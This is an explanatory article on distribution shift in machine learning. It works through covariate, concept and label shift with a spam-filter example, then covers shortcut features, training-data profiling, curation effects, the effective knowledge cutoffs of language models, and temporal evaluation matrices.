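# How models trained on past data fail when time, culture or an adversary changes their inputs, and how to measure it

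## Why models trained on past data fail on new data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following handwritten rules. To build a spam filter, for instance, engineers collect messages that people have already marked as spam or legitimate, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers mostly match those labels. The examples come from the past, from particular places and people, and usually from a period when nobody was trying to fool the model. Later the spam changes, a company sells the filter in another country, or a spammer works out what makes it flag a message. Accuracy then often falls, and the tests developers ran before release typically did not show that it would.

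### Held-out tests and what they assume

Before releasing a model, developers normally shuffle their labelled examples and set some aside. They train the model on the larger part and use its accuracy on the held-out part to estimate how it will do on cases it has never seen. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) explains that the random split makes the two parts alike. Both follow the same distribution, meaning that each combination of input and correct answer is equally likely to turn up in either. Statisticians call such test examples independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and accuracy on them is called in-distribution accuracy.

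When training and test data come from one fixed distribution, a model's error on its training examples is provably close to its true error, as Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) recall in *A theory of learning from different domains*. The guarantee covers only that distribution, so anyone who applies the measured error to next year's mail is assuming that the mail will come from the same distribution. A held-out test cannot check this assumption, because the held-out mail was drawn from the same distribution as the training mail.

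Some notation makes it easier to say what can go wrong. Write x for an input, such as a message, and y for its correct answer, such as "spam". The distribution of a setting is the joint probability P(x, y), and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

Distribution shift means that P_old(x, y), the distribution the training data came from, differs from P_new(x, y), the distribution in use. Since P(x, y) = P(x)P(y|x), the difference can come from a change in P(x), which is how often each input occurs, or in P(y|x), which is how often each answer is correct for a given input.

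### Three forms of shift in one spam filter

Suppose a spam filter flags every message that contains the word "invoice" and no others. In the training mail, 20% of messages contain the word, and 70% of those are spam. Of the remaining messages, 5% are spam. The filter classifies 70% of the "invoice" messages and 95% of the rest correctly, so its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.90. Spam makes up 18% of the training mail, and the filter catches 78% of it.

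Covariate shift is a change in how often inputs occur, P(x), while the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose the filter moves to an accounts department, where 60% of the mail contains "invoice". Accuracy falls to 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.80, because more of the mail contains the word and the filter is less accurate on those messages. Messages containing "invoice" are still spam 70% of the time, so a filter that sees only that word should still flag them.

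Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input, so P(y|x) changes. Suppose firms start billing by email just as a gang that sent fake invoices shuts down. The word still appears in 20% of mail, but only 20% of that mail is now spam. Accuracy is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.80 again. Counting words would not detect the change, but the rule is now less accurate than a filter that flags nothing, which would score 0.92.

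In label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. If we split the distribution the other way, as P(y) P(x|y), then P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. Suppose spam grows from 18% of mail to half. The word still appears in 78% of spam and 7% of legitimate mail, so the filter catches 78% of the spam and passes 93% of the legitimate mail, for an accuracy of about 0.85.

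Spammers can also learn the rule and stop using the word "invoice". The filter then flags only the 6% of mail that still contains it, all of which is legitimate, and lets every spam message through. Accuracy is 0.76, worse than the 0.82 without a filter.

| Setting | Mail with "invoice" | Spam among it | Spam among the rest | Spam in all mail | Accuracy | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
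| Training | 20% | 70% | 5% | 18% | 0.90 | 78% |
| Covariate shift | 60% | 70% | 5% | 44% | 0.80 | 95% |
| Concept shift | 20% | 20% | 5% | 8% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Label shift | 43% | 91% | 19% | 50% | 0.85 | 78% |
| Spammers drop the word | 6% | 0% | 19% | 18% | 0.76 | 0% |

Accuracy is 0.80 in both cases, but retraining would help only after the concept shift, where fresh labels would raise it to 0.92. In the accounts department, retraining on the same single word would not improve accuracy, because the rule is already the best one available.

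Amos Storkey illustrates covariate shift with a public smoking ban in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The ban changes how many people smoke, but not one person's risk of lung cancer given that person's own habits, so a correct model of the risk needs no adjustment. In the same book, Kanamori and Shimodaira discuss the exception, which is a model too simple to express the true relation. Such a model is accurate only where the training inputs were dense. If the new inputs lie elsewhere, it fits them poorly, and reweighting the training examples can help.

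The form a shift takes also depends on what counts as the input. If x records only whether a message contains the word "invoice", the spammers who stopped using it changed P(y|x), because a message without the word is now spam 19% of the time instead of 5%. If x is the full text, every message has the same correct label as before and the spammers are sending different texts, which is covariate shift. Adding inputs to a model may therefore turn one form of shift into another.

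The standard definitions add a condition about causes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "covariate shift" only when the input determines the answer, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. It uses "prior probability shift", its name for label shift, only when the answer produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. The paper sets aside cases where both factors change at once, describing them as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. This is slightly at odds with its remark that adversaries tend to produce this general kind of shift.

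### Causes, and some confusing names

These forms of shift describe how the probabilities changed but not the cause. Time can produce any of them. The end of the tax year fills inboxes with invoices, a new network of hijacked computers doubles the volume of spam, or billing habits change and the word "invoice" comes to mean something else. Moving a model between communities can also produce any of them. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then given to a new user. They expect it to help because they assume users generally agree about what spam is. If people in one place consider unsolicited offers a nuisance and people in another consider them useful news, that assumption fails and the same message needs a different label in each place. The remaining cause is deliberate manipulation, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues say can introduce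 any kind of shift.

A training set may also misrepresent the time and place it came from. Lenders learn whether a loan was repaid only for the applicants they accepted, so the records used to train a credit model contain no outcomes for rejected applicants. According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, this kind of selection can cause covariate shift if the chance of entering the training set depends only on the input, or label shift if it depends only on the answer. If it depends on both, any of the forms of shift is possible.

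Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond Incremental Processing*, used "concept drift" to mean concepts that change over time, and distinguished it from noise. When a prediction fails, their learning program, STAGGER, has to judge whether the feedback was wrong or the concept has started to change. A decade later, Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, described programs that learn only from a window of recent examples and bring back old rules when old conditions return. They attributed drift to a "hidden context", a circumstance that affects the answer but is missing from the input. Their idea of concept drift included differences between places and generations. Two of their examples are that mild weather means different things in Siberia and Central Africa, and that Beatles fans and the Depeche Mode generation had different ideas of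 a fashionable haircut. The survey chapter *The AQ Methods for Concept Drift* adds the adversary, listing spam detection alongside changing user preferences as a source of drift.

Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000. "Dataset shift" came from the 2009 book, which grew out of a 2006 workshop on learning when training and test inputs have different distributions. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues still found at least six names for the general problem, and one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), the reverse of the usual meaning. They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test distributions, and "distribution shift" now commonly means the same thing. In the title of an older paper, "concept drift" may mean concept shift alone or any change over time.

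"Cultural drift" has a broad and a narrow meaning, which are easy to confuse. Broadly, it is any change over time in a community's language, norms or judgments, whatever the reason. Anthropologists use the term more narrowly, for a trait that spreads or dies out by chance because a limited number of people happen to copy it. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, trace their use of the term to an analogy with genetic drift. The narrow meaning covers a pottery pattern that vanishes because its few makers had no pupils, but not a norm that changes because people argued about it and changed their minds.

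### Shortcut features

A spam filter that relies on the word "invoice" is fragile because the word doesn't make a message spam. It predicted spam in the training data because fraudsters happened to favour it at the time. A cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere is called a shortcut feature.

Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and position. The training data don't show which rule is intended, and all three pass an i.i.d. test because the held-out pictures have the same arrangement. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers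 moved the objects.

Real cases follow the same pattern. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland fail on cows at a beach. Geirhos and colleagues recount a case in which a model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there, but it had learned rather little about pneumonia itself. Testing it on more scans from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

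Curation, the selecting and labelling that turns raw records into a training set, can create shortcuts that don't hold outside that set. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) created one deliberately by filtering a collection of restaurant reviews, keeping only the positive ones that mention ambiance and the negative ones that do not. A model trained on the filtered set learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance was mentioned, even though every label was correct. The 4,279 counter-examples to this rule were left out of training and became the test set.

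However, a model may not use every pattern in its training data, and finding out which ones it uses takes an experiment. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the standard training set for this task, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether a model relies on such a pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to remove the pattern from sentences while keeping their meaning, then measure whether the classifier's probability for the associated answer drops. Of ten suspect patterns, the model BERT relied on nine and its successor RoBERTa on six, although both had the same training data. When they applied the test to models that judge whether reviews are favourable, they found correlations in the data but did not find that the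 models relied on any of them.

Agents, which are models that choose actions such as running a web search, are similarly uneven in which spurious patterns they learn. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers gave factual training questions a meaningless tag that looked like a search index. When the same tag appeared in maths problems, where searching is useless, the measure of search calls rose by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another. In the reverse experiment, they put code-like tags in maths training problems and found almost no extra use of the programming tool on a standard set of factual questions (changes of −0.3 and +0.7). The training data had the same imbalance in both experiments. Inspecting the data can therefore identify patterns that might mislead a model, but only tests on the trained model show which ones affect its behaviour.

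More data does not remove the problem. Geirhos and colleagues argue that large real-world datasets still contain many shortcut opportunities, because the biases that produce them are systematic and recur in a bigger sample. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar problem in language models, where chance associations in the training text lead to consistent errors that persist as models grow. The paper also reports that models make these errors with high confidence, so confidence is a poor way to detect them.

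### A bound on the damage

How bad can a shift be? Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that separates what a developer can measure from what they have to assume. Let h be the model's rule, ε_old(h) its error rate in the training setting and ε_new(h) its error rate in the new one. Then

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d + λ

A model's error in the new setting is at most its error in the training setting, plus a distance between the two input distributions, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both settings.

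The distance d depends on the family of rules under consideration. For each pair of rules in the family, the inputs on which they disagree may be more common in one setting than in the other, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d, because its definition doesn't involve labels. In practice, one trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it does, the larger the distance. With finite samples, the bound has a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow. The last quantity, λ, is the smallest value of ε_old + ε_new that any one rule in the family can reach.

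The bound follows from comparing h with the best joint rule, h*. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most ε_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound, where λ = ε_old(h*) + ε_new(h*).

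For the spam filter, the family has four rules: flag mail with the word, flag mail without it, flag everything, flag nothing. In the accounts department, the word's share moved from 20% to 60%, so ½ d is 0.40. The original rule is the best joint rule, with λ = 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. The bound is therefore 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80, against a true error of 0.20. After the concept shift, d is zero because the inputs are unchanged. The best joint rule is now to flag nothing, which errs on 18% of the old mail and 8% of the new, so the bound is 0.10 + 0 + 0.26 = 0.36. The true error is still 0.20. Both bounds are too loose to use as forecasts, but they are useful because they separate the terms a developer can measure without new labels from λ, which requires them. After the concept shift, the measurable terms add up to 0.10, half the filter's true error.

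No amount of unlabelled mail would reveal the difference, because λ includes an error rate in the new setting, and measuring an error rate requires correct answers. For example, two inboxes could have identical word counts, with "invoice" in 20% of the messages in each, but differ in how many of those messages are spam: 70% in the first, as in training, and 20% in the second. λ would then be 0.20 for the first inbox and 0.26 for the second, and the filter's error would be 0.10 for the first and 0.20 for the second. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also warns that a model may not transfer even when the distance between the inputs is zero. Alarms that monitor only a deployed model's inputs cannot detect this kind of change for the same reason.

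Even when the inputs visibly change, the kind of shift can be unclear. Suppose the share of mail containing "invoice" has risen to 43%. Spam now makes up about 33% of mail if this is covariate shift, and half if it is label shift. Both explanations fit the observed inputs. Tasche (2023) therefore calls estimating the new share of each answer an ill-posed task, and notes that the usual solution is to assume one form of shift or the other on causal grounds. The alternative is to label some of the new messages, and a small sample may be enough. Of fifty new "invoice" messages, about 35 would be spam under covariate shift, about 46 under label shift, and ten under the concept shift described earlier.

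### What sets an adversary apart

A spammer changes the mail in response to the filter and picks changes that cause errors, whereas tax seasons and foreign customers change it for unrelated reasons. In the example, the move to the accounts department altered the make-up of the mail by 40 percentage points and raised the error rate by 10 points. The spammers rewrote only the spam that contained the word, which was 14% of all mail, but the filter misclassified every message they rewrote, so the error rate rose by 14 points.

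Shortcut features are a natural target for adversaries, since a spammer can drop one word without spoiling the fraud. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe adversaries who continually adapt their inputs to the classifier's output, so after a developer retrains the filter on new spam, spammers can work out how to evade it again. Past accuracy is weak evidence of how a model will handle manipulation, because it is averaged over changes that nobody designed to fool the model. Tests against manipulation therefore look for the worst input an adversary could produce within stated limits.

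In the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amir Globerson and co-workers treat the loss of input features as a game between two players. One builds the classifier, and the other deletes the features whose loss would hurt it most. The builder's best strategy is to spread the decision over many features, so that no small set of deletions can overturn it. On handwritten digits and spam, a classifier built this way did better than a standard one when features were missing.

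## Finding out what the training data cover

An evaluator can predict many of a model's failures before testing it by writing a profile of its training data. A useful profile has one line each for dates, places, languages, sources, annotators (the people or programs that supplied the labels) and filters (the rules for keeping or removing records). It ends with the expected shifts and the people who would gain from manipulating the model. The table shows the six data lines for the spam filter, assuming an Irish company built it.

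| Line | Entry for the spam filter | How to find out if nobody wrote it down | Shift to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Mail from 2023 and 2024 | Read the time stamps, or test the model on dated facts | New scams, new billing habits |
| Places | Offices in Ireland | Search a sample for place names | Offices abroad |
| Languages | 97% English | Run a language detector on a sample | Customers who write in Polish |
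| Sources | Staff inboxes | Trace a sample of records to their origin | Mail sent to a public address |
| Annotators | Staff who clicked "report spam" | Ask new people to relabel a sample | Users with other ideas of what spam is |
| Filters | The mail server had already deleted some messages | Compare the set with unfiltered mail | A new server that deletes less |

The list of people who would gain from manipulating this filter starts with fraudsters and marketers. It should also include anyone who can click "report spam", because false reports could poison the training data. The annotator line should include the annotators' countries, since people in different countries often disagree about the right label.

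Some developers publish part of this information in a datasheet or data card, standard forms for describing a dataset. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, point out that these forms lack the detail needed to trace dates. For instance, a card may list a web crawl without making clear that the crawl contains extra copies of Wikipedia. Many companies don't release their training data, so evaluators have to work from similar public datasets or from the model's own answers.

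### Estimating places from captions

Pictures scraped from the web rarely come with a reliable location. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) estimated locations from the captions. They studied three large collections of English-captioned pictures that developers use to train image models. For each of 20 common nouns, such as "house", "kitchen", "road" and "flag", they sampled up to a million captions containing the word.

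A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first picked out any place names in the caption. A program looked these up in GeoNames, a database of the world's places, and the language model then used the matches to choose a country. This helps with names like Cambridge, which could be in Britain or the United States. A separate classifier discarded pictures that didn't show the thing named in the caption, such as a photo captioned "house" that showed the people inside instead. On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method assigned were correct, and it found 93% of the countries it should have found.

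The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions with an identifiable country, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, one of the three collections, the number of pictures from a country correlated much more strongly with its GDP (0.84) than with its population (0.26).

Between 55% and 58% of the English captions gave no clue to the country, as did over 80% of those for kitchens. The shares therefore describe a minority of the pictures. People may well leave out the country when it seems obvious to them, so the other pictures could come from a rather different mix of countries. Picture counts are also a poor measure of variety. Norway had more pictures than Mexico, but most of Norway's showed mountains, bridges and scenic views, while Mexico's covered a wider range of subjects.

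Whether a country's share of the pictures is too small depends on what it should match. Basu and colleagues compared the shares for eight of the things pictured with real-world statistics, and counted a country as under-represented if its share of the pictures was less than two-thirds of its real share. By that standard, 47.5% of countries were under-represented in pictures of houses and 4.9% in pictures of islands. Someone evaluating a particular product would do better to compare each country's share of the pictures with its share of the product's users.

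The languages in a dataset are easier to count than the places it covers, but they are a poor substitute. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, found that, in a large collection of web text, 74% of the Portuguese documents with cultural content and an identifiable location concerned Brazil and only 11% concerned Portugal. A profile that recorded only "Portuguese" would miss this imbalance. They also found that adding more languages to a dataset kept widening the range of places it covered, while the overall share of cultural content soon levelled off.

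### How curation creates blind spots

Suppose a filter keeps a record x with probability s(x), and keeps a share S of all records. The distribution of inputs after filtering is then

P_filtered(x) = s(x) P_raw(x) / S

If photos of West African food make up 4% of a raw collection, and the filter keeps 10% of them but 50% of everything else, then S is 0.484 and the share of these photos falls to 0.004 / 0.484, or 0.8%. A test set held out from the filtered data has the same 0.8%. A model that got all of these photos wrong would lose less than one point of in-distribution accuracy, but four points on the raw collection.

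A filter can unintentionally narrow what the training data cover. Many developers filter captioned pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits its picture, and drop the pairs with low scores. This removes many captions that have nothing to do with the picture. But if CLIP's own training data contained few examples of a dish or garment, CLIP may give an accurate caption for it a low score.

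*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested what is lost by using such filters and whether a much larger unfiltered collection helps. The researchers gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, removing only harmful images and personal information, and drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model processed 100 billion pairs during training, going through the full collection once, the 10-billion subset ten times or the 1-billion subset a hundred times. Because every model used the same amount of computation, any difference in the results comes from training on new pairs instead of repeats.

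The researchers trained models of three sizes. The table gives their error rates with 10 billion and then 100 billion different pairs. Dollar Street contains photos of household objects from homes at different income levels around the world, and GeoDE contains photos of objects from six world regions.

| Test | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 Western-centred tests | 35.1% → 35.1% | 27.6% → 26.9% | 24.5% → 24.5% |
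| Dollar Street: guess where the photo was taken | 75.8% → 72.1% | 64.1% → 58.3% | 59.1% → 53.7% |
| Dollar Street: recognise the object | 51.9% → 51.6% | 48.1% → 49.0% | 48.6% → 47.4% |
| GeoDE: guess the country | 71.5% → 71.4% | 62.3% → 57.8% | 50.2% → 47.6% |
| GeoDE: recognise the object | 8.3% → 8.7% | 5.9% → 4.9% | 4.9% → 4.8% |

The extra data made no significant difference on the Western-centred tests (p = 0.9) but made a significant one on the cultural tests (p = 0.002). In the paper's leading example, the medium model's accuracy at guessing where Dollar Street photos were taken rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Wang and colleagues conclude that data on this scale are vital for inclusive systems.

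That conclusion mixes two abilities. Three of the six cultural tests measure how well a model identifies where a photo was taken, and the other three measure how well it recognizes what the photo shows. Averaged over the three model sizes, the extra data cut errors by 3.6 points on the location tests and by only 0.5 points on the recognition tests. Someone in Nairobi who wants a phone to identify a stove gains very little from a model that is better at guessing that the photo comes from Kenya.

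The large model already recognised over 95% of the objects in GeoDE, so it had little room to improve. There was much more room on Dollar Street, but recognition improved by at most 1.2 points and got slightly worse for the medium model. The large model recognised 34.1% of objects in the poorest group of homes, up from 33.9%, and 66.1% in the richest group.

### What quality filters cost and what they gain

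To test filters, Wang and colleagues trained the medium model on three sets of 5 billion pairs: a random sample of the English data, a set chosen with CLIP, and a set chosen with a classifier they had trained on the raw multilingual data. After 30 billion training examples, the CLIP-filtered model made fewer errors than the random-sample model on the Western-centred tests (22.1% against 23.2%) but more on the cultural tests (55.0% against 49.5%). The classifier-filtered model made more errors than the random-sample model on both (23.4% and 61.8%).

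The filters again mainly made models worse at guessing locations. With the CLIP filter, errors on the Dollar Street location test rose from 72.5% to 82.8%, while errors in recognising GeoDE objects rose from 6.2% to 7.2%. Those recognition errors rose for photos from every region, including Europe (5.2% to 6.0%) and Africa (7.9% to 8.4%). The second filter improved object recognition on Dollar Street by about two points, but raised errors on a test of landmarks from 44.2% to 70.2%. So there is good evidence that these filters remove information about places, and weaker evidence that they make everyday objects from poorer countries harder to recognise.

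The case for filtering is strongest when training is short, as it is for a developer with a small budget. After 1 billion examples, the CLIP-filtered model led by 3.4 points on the Western-centred tests and trailed by 0.8 on the cultural tests. By 30 billion examples, its lead had shrunk to 1.1 points and its deficit had grown to 5.5. Some filtering is also necessary for reasons other than accuracy. Even the "unfiltered" collection left out harmful images and private data, and the researchers removed copies of test images so that the models couldn't score well by memorising them.

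Changing the mix of languages reduced errors in underrepresented languages more than adding data did. Seven languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Maori, together made up only 0.8% of the collection. Wang and colleagues repeated examples in these languages until each made up 1% of the training mix, then tested whether the medium model could match pictures with captions. With 100 billion pairs, the average error in the seven languages fell from 75.0% to 70.1%, while errors in the better-represented languages rose from 45.4% to 45.8%. With a rebalanced set of 10 billion pairs, the error in the seven languages was 72.0%, still lower than with the full collection before rebalancing. At the larger scale, rebalancing worsened results on the Western-centred tests by about 0.7 points.

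### Cultural content in later training stages

Developers curate data for each stage of a language model's training. They pretrain the model on a huge body of web text, then post-train it on smaller sets of instructions, rated answers and worked reasoning problems. Sahu and colleagues had a language model check whether each of 5.6 million examples from public datasets involved cultural knowledge, customs, preferences or biases. They found cultural content in 65.0% of the web text, 12.1% of the instruction set, 17.9% of the set of rated answers and 0.8% of the reasoning set.

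The paper describes a consistent decline, but the share is higher among the rated answers than among the instructions. The four datasets also come from different makers, so the figures don't show how the share changes during any one model's training. The 65.0% may be too high because the sample contained 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each of 79 other languages, which gives small languages far more weight than they have on the web. The researchers also tagged whole web documents but only the prompts in the post-training sets. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

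Even so, the drop after pretraining is too large for these problems to explain easily. Post-training sets contain a lot of maths and code, which accounts for part of it, but the cultural share also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88% of the web text to 49% of the instructions, 36% of the rated answers and 26% of the reasoning problems. Post-training data can have a higher share, as in the Aya dataset, for which a multilingual community wrote the instructions and where it was 68.0%.

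The simplest way of putting cultural content back did little good. Sahu and colleagues further trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 474,800 examples they had tagged as cultural. Its accuracy rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms, fell by 0.8 points on a test of everyday cultural knowledge and didn't change on a test of social bias. Its maths score fell by 5.0 points.

In a second experiment, they trained the base version of the model on the full instruction set, with the tags for culture, place, subject and task attached to the examples as text. Compared with training on the same examples without tags, this raised accuracy by 8.0 points on social norms and 6.0 on social bias without lowering it on maths, but accuracy on cultural knowledge fell by 1.0 point. The gains came from labelling content that was already in the data, although the paper's subtitle is "You Can't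 Align What isn't in the Data".

### When the data really end

Developers usually state a cutoff date for a language model's training data, but the information the model has learned may effectively stop much earlier. Cheng and colleagues called these dates the reported cutoff and the effective cutoff, and showed that a single model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources.

The researchers took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the one when Wikipedia best matched what the model learned. For RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, that month was in mid-2019.

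RedPajama's training data are public, so the researchers could look for the cause. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the data were versions from before 2023. New web crawls pick up a lot of old text, and the programs that delete duplicates miss copies with small differences. Models trained on an older collection, the Pile, matched their stated Wikipedia date of March 2020 because the Pile's makers deliberately included that month's copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on the Pile with duplicates removed had an earlier effective date.

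Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asks models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for sudden drops in answer quality. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came at September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, had one drop at February 2023 and another at December 2024, and it refused nearly half of the questions about the period in between. A single cutoff date can't describe that pattern, and *HALLMARK* (2026) notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, now distinguishes a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff".

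The effective date also depends on the subject. Using news questions, Pęzik and colleagues put the cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.3 at October 2023, close to the stated December 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on share prices, inflation figures and other American financial facts, and found that its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. That date is somewhat uncertain because Llama answered only 43% of these questions correctly overall, compared with 27% for guessing, so the drop was small and hard to locate. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly, and its estimated cutoff matched the stated one of September 2024. *FinCutBench* (2026) found that financial knowledge varies even between companies and types of fact.

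Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but its answers about news stayed accurate until late 2024. When Qian and colleagues let GPT-5 mark each financial fact as known or unknown, it answered correctly on 61% of the facts it marked unknown. An indirect check may work better. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers the year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it associates with different years, and finds that this matches the end of the pretraining data well. Training data can also include later text than intended. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), talkie, a model meant to contain nothing later than 1930, correctly identifies the US president of 1936.

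The dates line of a profile should therefore give the stated cutoff and a measured date for each subject that matters to the application. The expected shifts should include the years after those dates. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the topics, grammar and meaning of text in three large web collections moved steadily away from where they began, and that models did worse the further apart in time their training and test texts were. The loss was greater when models trained on older text and were tested on newer text than the other way round, and deployed models always face text newer than their training data.

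## Measuring how accuracy falls over time

A random split hides decay because it puts examples from every period into both the training part and the test part. Suppose the developers of the spam filter have two years of mail, and the concept shift described earlier happened between the first year and the second, so that the share of messages containing "invoice" that were spam fell from 70% to 20%. If they shuffle the two years together, 45% of the "invoice" messages in each part are spam. The best rule is then to flag nothing, and its accuracy is 0.87 on both the training mail and the held-out mail, so the developers can't tell that anything changed. If they train on the first year only and test on the second, they see accuracy fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

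The split by date is closer to real use, because a random split lets the model train on examples from the period it is tested on, and it won't have such examples once it is in service. The difference in accuracy between the two splits can be even larger for malware detectors, because malware authors change their programs on purpose.

### What one split by date shows

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much that helps. It is a benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing methods, with six tasks that use dated records. Models predict a pupil's gender from an American yearbook portrait, land use from a satellite picture, whether a hospital patient will be readmitted within 15 days, whether a patient will die in hospital, a news story's section from its headline, and a scientific paper's subject from its title.

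For each task the researchers chose a cutoff date, such as 1970 for the portraits. They trained one model only on records from before the cutoff and another on records from all years, then tested both on the same later records. The scores in the table are accuracy in per cent, except for deaths in hospital, where the score is the AUC. This is the chance (in per cent) that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived.

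| Task | Training years | Later years | Later years, best alternative method | Later years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 | 94.6 |
| Satellite pictures | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 | 91.0 |
| News headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 78.1 |
| Scientific papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 | 52.1 |

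In five of the six tasks, training on all years recovered at least about four-fifths of the drop in performance, so the models trained only on past records failed on later ones mainly because they had seen no recent examples. In the sixth task, readmission, the model trained on all years did worse than the one trained only on the past. This comparison requires keeping the test records out of the all-years training set, because otherwise the model will score well on examples it has memorised.

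(The yearbook row is a little uncertain. When Yao and colleagues compare the two kinds of training, they list the past-only model at 82.0% instead of 79.5%. That number and the worst-year score beside it match their results for a different training method, so it looks like a copying error.)

Yao and colleagues also tested twelve alternatives to ordinary training, which simply minimises the average error on the training examples. Some update the model one period at a time. Others look for patterns that hold across several stretches of time, train first on unlabelled pictures, or average the model's parameters during training. None consistently beat ordinary training. Even the best method for each task recovered only 57% of the lost accuracy on scientific papers, 26% on portraits and none on satellite pictures. A developer could identify that method only after seeing the later records.

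We can't use the benchmark to estimate how common decay is, because Yao and colleagues only accepted datasets on which accuracy dropped substantially. Their abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops for ordinary training average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score.

### The temporal drift matrix

A single split gives a result that depends on the chosen date. In the yearbook test, models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on photos from the early 1990s than on photos from the early 1980s, so a test that stopped in 1986 would have made them look worse. A temporal drift matrix repeats the test for every possible cutoff. The evaluator divides the data into K consecutive periods and trains K models, each on all the data up to the end of one period. The entry M_ij is the accuracy of the model trained up to period i when it is tested on period j. Here is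 an invented example with three periods:

| Trained up to | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Period 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Period 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On the diagonal, each model meets held-out examples from the last period it trained on. Entries to the right of the diagonal come from periods after the model's cutoff, and entries to the left come from earlier periods that were part of its training. Three averages summarise the matrix:

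In-distribution accuracy = mean of M_ii = (0.90 + 0.91 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.91

Future accuracy = mean of M_ij for j > i = (0.84 + 0.78 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.823

Decay = 0.91 − 0.823 = 0.087

For measures where lower is better, such as squared error, the subtraction is reversed so that positive decay always means worse performance.

The top row of the matrix shows one model's accuracy falling from 0.90 to 0.84 to 0.78 as the test data get newer. The last column shows how much newer training data help on a fixed set of test examples, here raising accuracy from 0.78 to 0.92. Averaging the entries that have the same gap between cutoff and test gives a forgetting curve, which falls from 0.91 with no gap to 0.845 after one period and 0.78 after two.

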